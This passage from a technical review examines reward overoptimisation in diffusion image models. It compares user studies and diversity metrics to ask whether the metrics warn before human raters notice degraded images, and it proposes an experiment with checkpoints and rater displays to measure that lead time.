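Comparisons of runs with and without a KL penalty at similar rewards give conflicting results. Liang and colleagues saw similar hacking in both, whereas only the run without the penalty collapsed in Liu and colleagues' PickScore experiment. The type of failure could explain the difference. A KL penalty may do little to stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but it can still discourage the model from settling on one image among many that score equally well. Testing this directly would require tracking diversity and human ratings in both kinds of run at several levels of reward.

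Kang and colleagues plot their metrics against the training reward, so differences in training speed don't distort the comparison. As the aesthetic score rose under ReFL and DRaFT, held-out prompt-alignment scores and diversity both fell sharply, with little sign of a long period in which only diversity declined. DDPO lost diversity rapidly without reaching a comparable aesthetic score. The lead time may therefore depend on the optimiser even when the reward is the same.

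### What finished models can show about order

Most user studies compare models only after training has finished. These comparisons can still provide some information about whether the metrics move before raters notice damage, if damage stays visible once it appears.

| Diversity alarm by $T$? | Raters object by $T$? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The alarm comes first |
| No | Yes | The raters object first |
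| Yes | Yes | The order is unknown |
| No | No | The order is unknown |

A finished model is therefore evidence about timing only if exactly one kind of damage has appeared. To establish that, raters must compare the model with earlier checkpoints from the same run. Most studies instead compare it with a model from a competing method, which weakens any conclusion about which damage came first.

Four of the papers with user studies evaluated models in quite different ways.

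| Study | What raters saw from each model | Size | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena and colleagues | nine images for one prompt | 36 people, over 1,500 votes | AIG with DRaFT |
| Sorokin and colleagues | a row of images for one prompt | 20 people, 4,800 votes | ImageReFL with ReFL |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | one image for each of 100 prompts | 20 people | D²-Align with FLUX and three other methods |
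| Chen and colleagues, second study | 80 sets of images | 20 people | the same five models |
| Kim and colleagues | sets of four images | 60 sets, three annotators each | TextNorm with the base model and two other rewards |

Sorokin and colleagues' study is the most informative about whether the metrics move before raters notice a change. Raters answered separate questions about diversity, agreement with the prompt and visual appeal, and could choose "no preference". The next table shows how often they chose ImageReFL over ReFL. Its last column shows how much higher ImageReFL scored on average on ImageReward, which neither method used in training.

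| Base model and training reward | More diverse | Better match to prompt | More appealing | ImageReward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% | +0.015 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 74.1% | 56.5% | 73.3% | +0.083 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% | +0.044 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 77.3% | 60.8% | 68.8% | +0.041 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, raters could see that ReFL's images were less varied but didn't find them less appealing. This suggests that people can see a loss of diversity before they start to dislike the images. The evidence is fairly strong because raters judged whole rows of images, so repetition could have lowered a row's appeal.

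The 45.9% is compatible with raters having no preference, so it doesn't show that they preferred the less varied model. If the votes were spread evenly across the four setups and three questions, each figure would rest on at most 400 votes. The standard error would then be about 2.5 percentage points, or more if annotators tended to agree on the same images.

In the other three setups, ReFL did worse than ImageReFL on both diversity and appeal. These results don't show which problem appeared first. ImageReFL is also a different method rather than an earlier ReFL checkpoint, so even the first setup doesn't establish that ReFL's images had not yet passed their peak appeal.

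The last column is a small test of whether held-out scores can substitute for raters. ImageReFL scored higher than ReFL on ImageReward in all four setups, but by the smallest margin in the one where raters didn't find its images more appealing. ReFL scored higher on the training reward every time. With only four comparisons this could be a coincidence, but it supports using a held-out score rather than the training reward when human ratings are unavailable.

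In Tan and colleagues' small user study, raters saw a difference in diversity but no clear difference in quality, which is consistent with the result from Sorokin and colleagues' first setup. However, the study compared two methods rather than two stages of one run.

In Jena and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants favoured AIG over DRaFT on both diversity and quality, and the match to the prompt didn't suffer. For each vote, a website chose one of 40 prompts at random and showed nine images from each model, selected from 50. Participants chose AIG, DRaFT or "equal". Some people voted much more often than others, but the results were similar when every participant had equal weight. Because the finished DRaFT models had lost on both measures, the study can't show whether diversity or quality declined first. The quality ratings may also partly reflect repetition, because raters judged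 all nine images together.

### Comparisons with the base model

Chen and colleagues included the base model, FLUX, in both studies. In the single-image study, evaluators picked the best of five images made from the same prompt and seed. They chose D²-Align in 61.7% of cases for detail, 52.2% for agreement with the prompt and 48.2% overall. For the reason given earlier, these percentages don't directly measure mode collapse.

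In the second study, raters chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetitive images. For tone, they chose FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

These percentages understate how often people might accept a model's images, since a model that always came second would receive no votes. Counting only the votes for FLUX and Flow-GRPO, we can roughly estimate that FLUX would win a direct comparison 78% of the time on tone and 68% on style. This assumes that removing the other three models wouldn't change the ratio of votes between these two.

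People shown sets of images preferred the base model, FLUX, to the version fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, so raters could notice a decline by the end of the 300 training steps. The fine-tuned model's DivGenBench scores had also fallen below FLUX's by then, so it remains unknown whether the scores fell before raters could notice a decline. Raters were also asked to judge variety and prompt-following together, and the fine-tuned model had become worse at both, so their preference may not reflect variety alone.

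Human ratings of prompt agreement and image quality can move in different directions, as Kim and colleagues' 2024 evaluation showed. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with TextNorm, a reward that also scores an image against similar but incorrect prompts. A photograph of two dogs should score higher for "two dogs" than for "three dogs". With supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on prompt agreement, and image quality was comparable. With reinforcement learning, prompt agreement improved more, but image quality suffered. When raters notice overoptimization in a run would therefore depend on whether they are asked about prompt agreement or image quality.

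Kim and colleagues also showed example images of excessive optimisation, but their human evaluation used only one checkpoint per model. For each reward, they chose the earliest checkpoint at which the most images outscored the base model's on that same reward. This stopping rule is reasonable if the reward is accurate, but with a flawed reward it can select a checkpoint well past the point where human raters first notice overoptimisation. Human ratings of earlier and later checkpoints would have shown whether this happened.

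### When the images get worse first

Object-counting rewards provide the clearest reason to expect a short or negative lead time, because backgrounds can disappear very early in training. A person can notice an empty background in a single image, without seeing a grid of samples. Losing backgrounds also makes images more alike, so a diversity alarm might go off at about the same time.

*GRPO-Guard* offers a possible explanation for such rapid damage. Flow-GRPO is meant to limit each update by clipping the importance ratio, which measures how much more likely a denoising step has become since the model generated it. When the ratio for a successful step rises above a set limit, the method should stop reinforcing that step. But in the reported Flow-GRPO runs, the ratio never reached this limit at any denoising step, so clipping never restrained the reinforcement of successful steps.

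In early sampling steps, the damaged model's predicted images contained little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. In late steps, the model couldn't refine details and left noise in the finished image. The first failure reduces the variety of scenes, and the second makes individual images worse. If both failures develop together, diversity metrics won't give much warning.

When raters notice overoptimization could also depend on what they are asked to judge. A rater who checks only whether an image contains three apples may prefer a plain background, because the apples are easier to count. A rater who wants an attractive illustration would probably object much sooner. *GRPO-Guard* reports relatively minor reward hacking with PickScore, so the time between the metrics moving and raters noticing a drop in image quality may be longer with preference rewards than with rule-based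 ones.

In other cases, a diversity metric may barely fall even though the images have become poor, as in Kang and colleagues' comparison of PPO and SEIKO.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

PPO's images were 83% as diverse as those from SQDF, Kang and colleagues' own method, but had a far lower ImageReward. They were more diverse than SEIKO-UCB's images but had a lower ImageReward than those too. Judging by ImageReward, PPO's images had probably stopped matching their prompts, and raters might have noticed this before a diversity metric showed a problem. The evidence is uncertain because PPO's ImageReward varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 1.30).

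Artifacts can even raise diversity, as they did when Bao and colleagues' repair method produced degenerate images. An alarm triggered only by falling diversity would miss this, but one triggered by any departure from the base model's range could detect it. Some metrics would give no warning in any of these cases. For example, policy entropy stays constant by construction in the flow-matching models that Tan and colleagues studied.

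### An experiment that would measure lead time

A suitable experiment would save many checkpoints from each run and compute the metrics on all of them. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point. Their method adds to the reward a term for the whole distribution of images, and they compare it with other methods at matched reward. They evaluate the reward every 10 steps, repeat training with three random seeds, and use 256 prompts with 64 image seeds each. A full evaluation therefore has 16,384 images, enough to measure diversity within prompts as well as between them.

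The experiment should include at least three rewards, because different rewards seem to cause different failures. It could use PickScore as a preference reward, GenEval as a rule-based reward, and the LAION aesthetic predictor as a reward that ignores the prompt. For each reward, the researchers could include a cautious run with a low learning rate or a strong KL penalty. If raters never found that run's images worse, the run would show whether the metrics give false alarms.

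Human raters would need to see only some of the checkpoints, perhaps ten per run. Separate groups should judge three displays, so that people who have seen a grid don't start looking for repetition in single images:

- one image from each of two checkpoints, using the same prompt and seed
- nine images from each checkpoint, using one prompt and nine seeds
- nine images from each checkpoint, using nine prompts

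The second display would reveal mode collapse, and the third style narrowing. Prompts should leave some attributes open, so that they test variety rather than prompt-following. Raters should first choose the images they prefer and only then judge quality, agreement with the prompt and variety, since asking about variety earlier would draw attention to it. Asking raters to count the different values of a named attribute should make their answers about variety more reliable.

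Each checkpoint should be compared with the best earlier checkpoint. If the researchers used the same votes to choose that earlier checkpoint and to test whether people prefer it, they would favour checkpoints that won by luck. They could avoid this by using half the votes for the choice and the other half for the test. They should also fix the alarm thresholds before seeing any human ratings.

With three rewards, three training seeds, ten checkpoints, three displays and 200 votes per comparison, the main experiment would require 54,000 votes, plus those needed to choose the opponents and rate the cautious runs. A pilot with one PickScore run, ten checkpoints, two displays and 200 votes per comparison would need 4,000 votes, fewer than Sorokin and colleagues collected. It could show whether the display matters as much as suggested earlier, but not whether the result applies to other rewards.

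An even cheaper pilot could avoid fine-tuning altogether. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the base model makes $n$ images and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Kim and colleagues tried this with $n$ equal to 16, 64 and 256 and observed that the images selected by one reward, BLIP-2, got worse as $n$ increased. The standard formula for the KL divergence from the base model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

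which gives about 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 for these values. Repeating the selection with fresh batches would produce a grid for each $n$, and raters could compare the grids just as they would compare checkpoints. However, best-of-$n$ can select only images that the base model already makes. It could test how raters respond to a gradual loss of variety, but not when training creates new artifacts.

In the main experiment, each run would give a lead time for every metric and display. Resampling the prompts and repeating the analysis would show how uncertain each lead time is. The experiment should also compare the metrics with simpler alarms, such as a fall in a held-out score or a fixed number of training steps.

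If a diversity metric consistently changed before raters objected to single images but at the same time as they objected to grids, it would mainly be a cheap substitute for showing people grids. If it also changed before raters objected to grids, and stayed within its normal range in the cautious runs, developers could use it to stop training before users noticed the damage.
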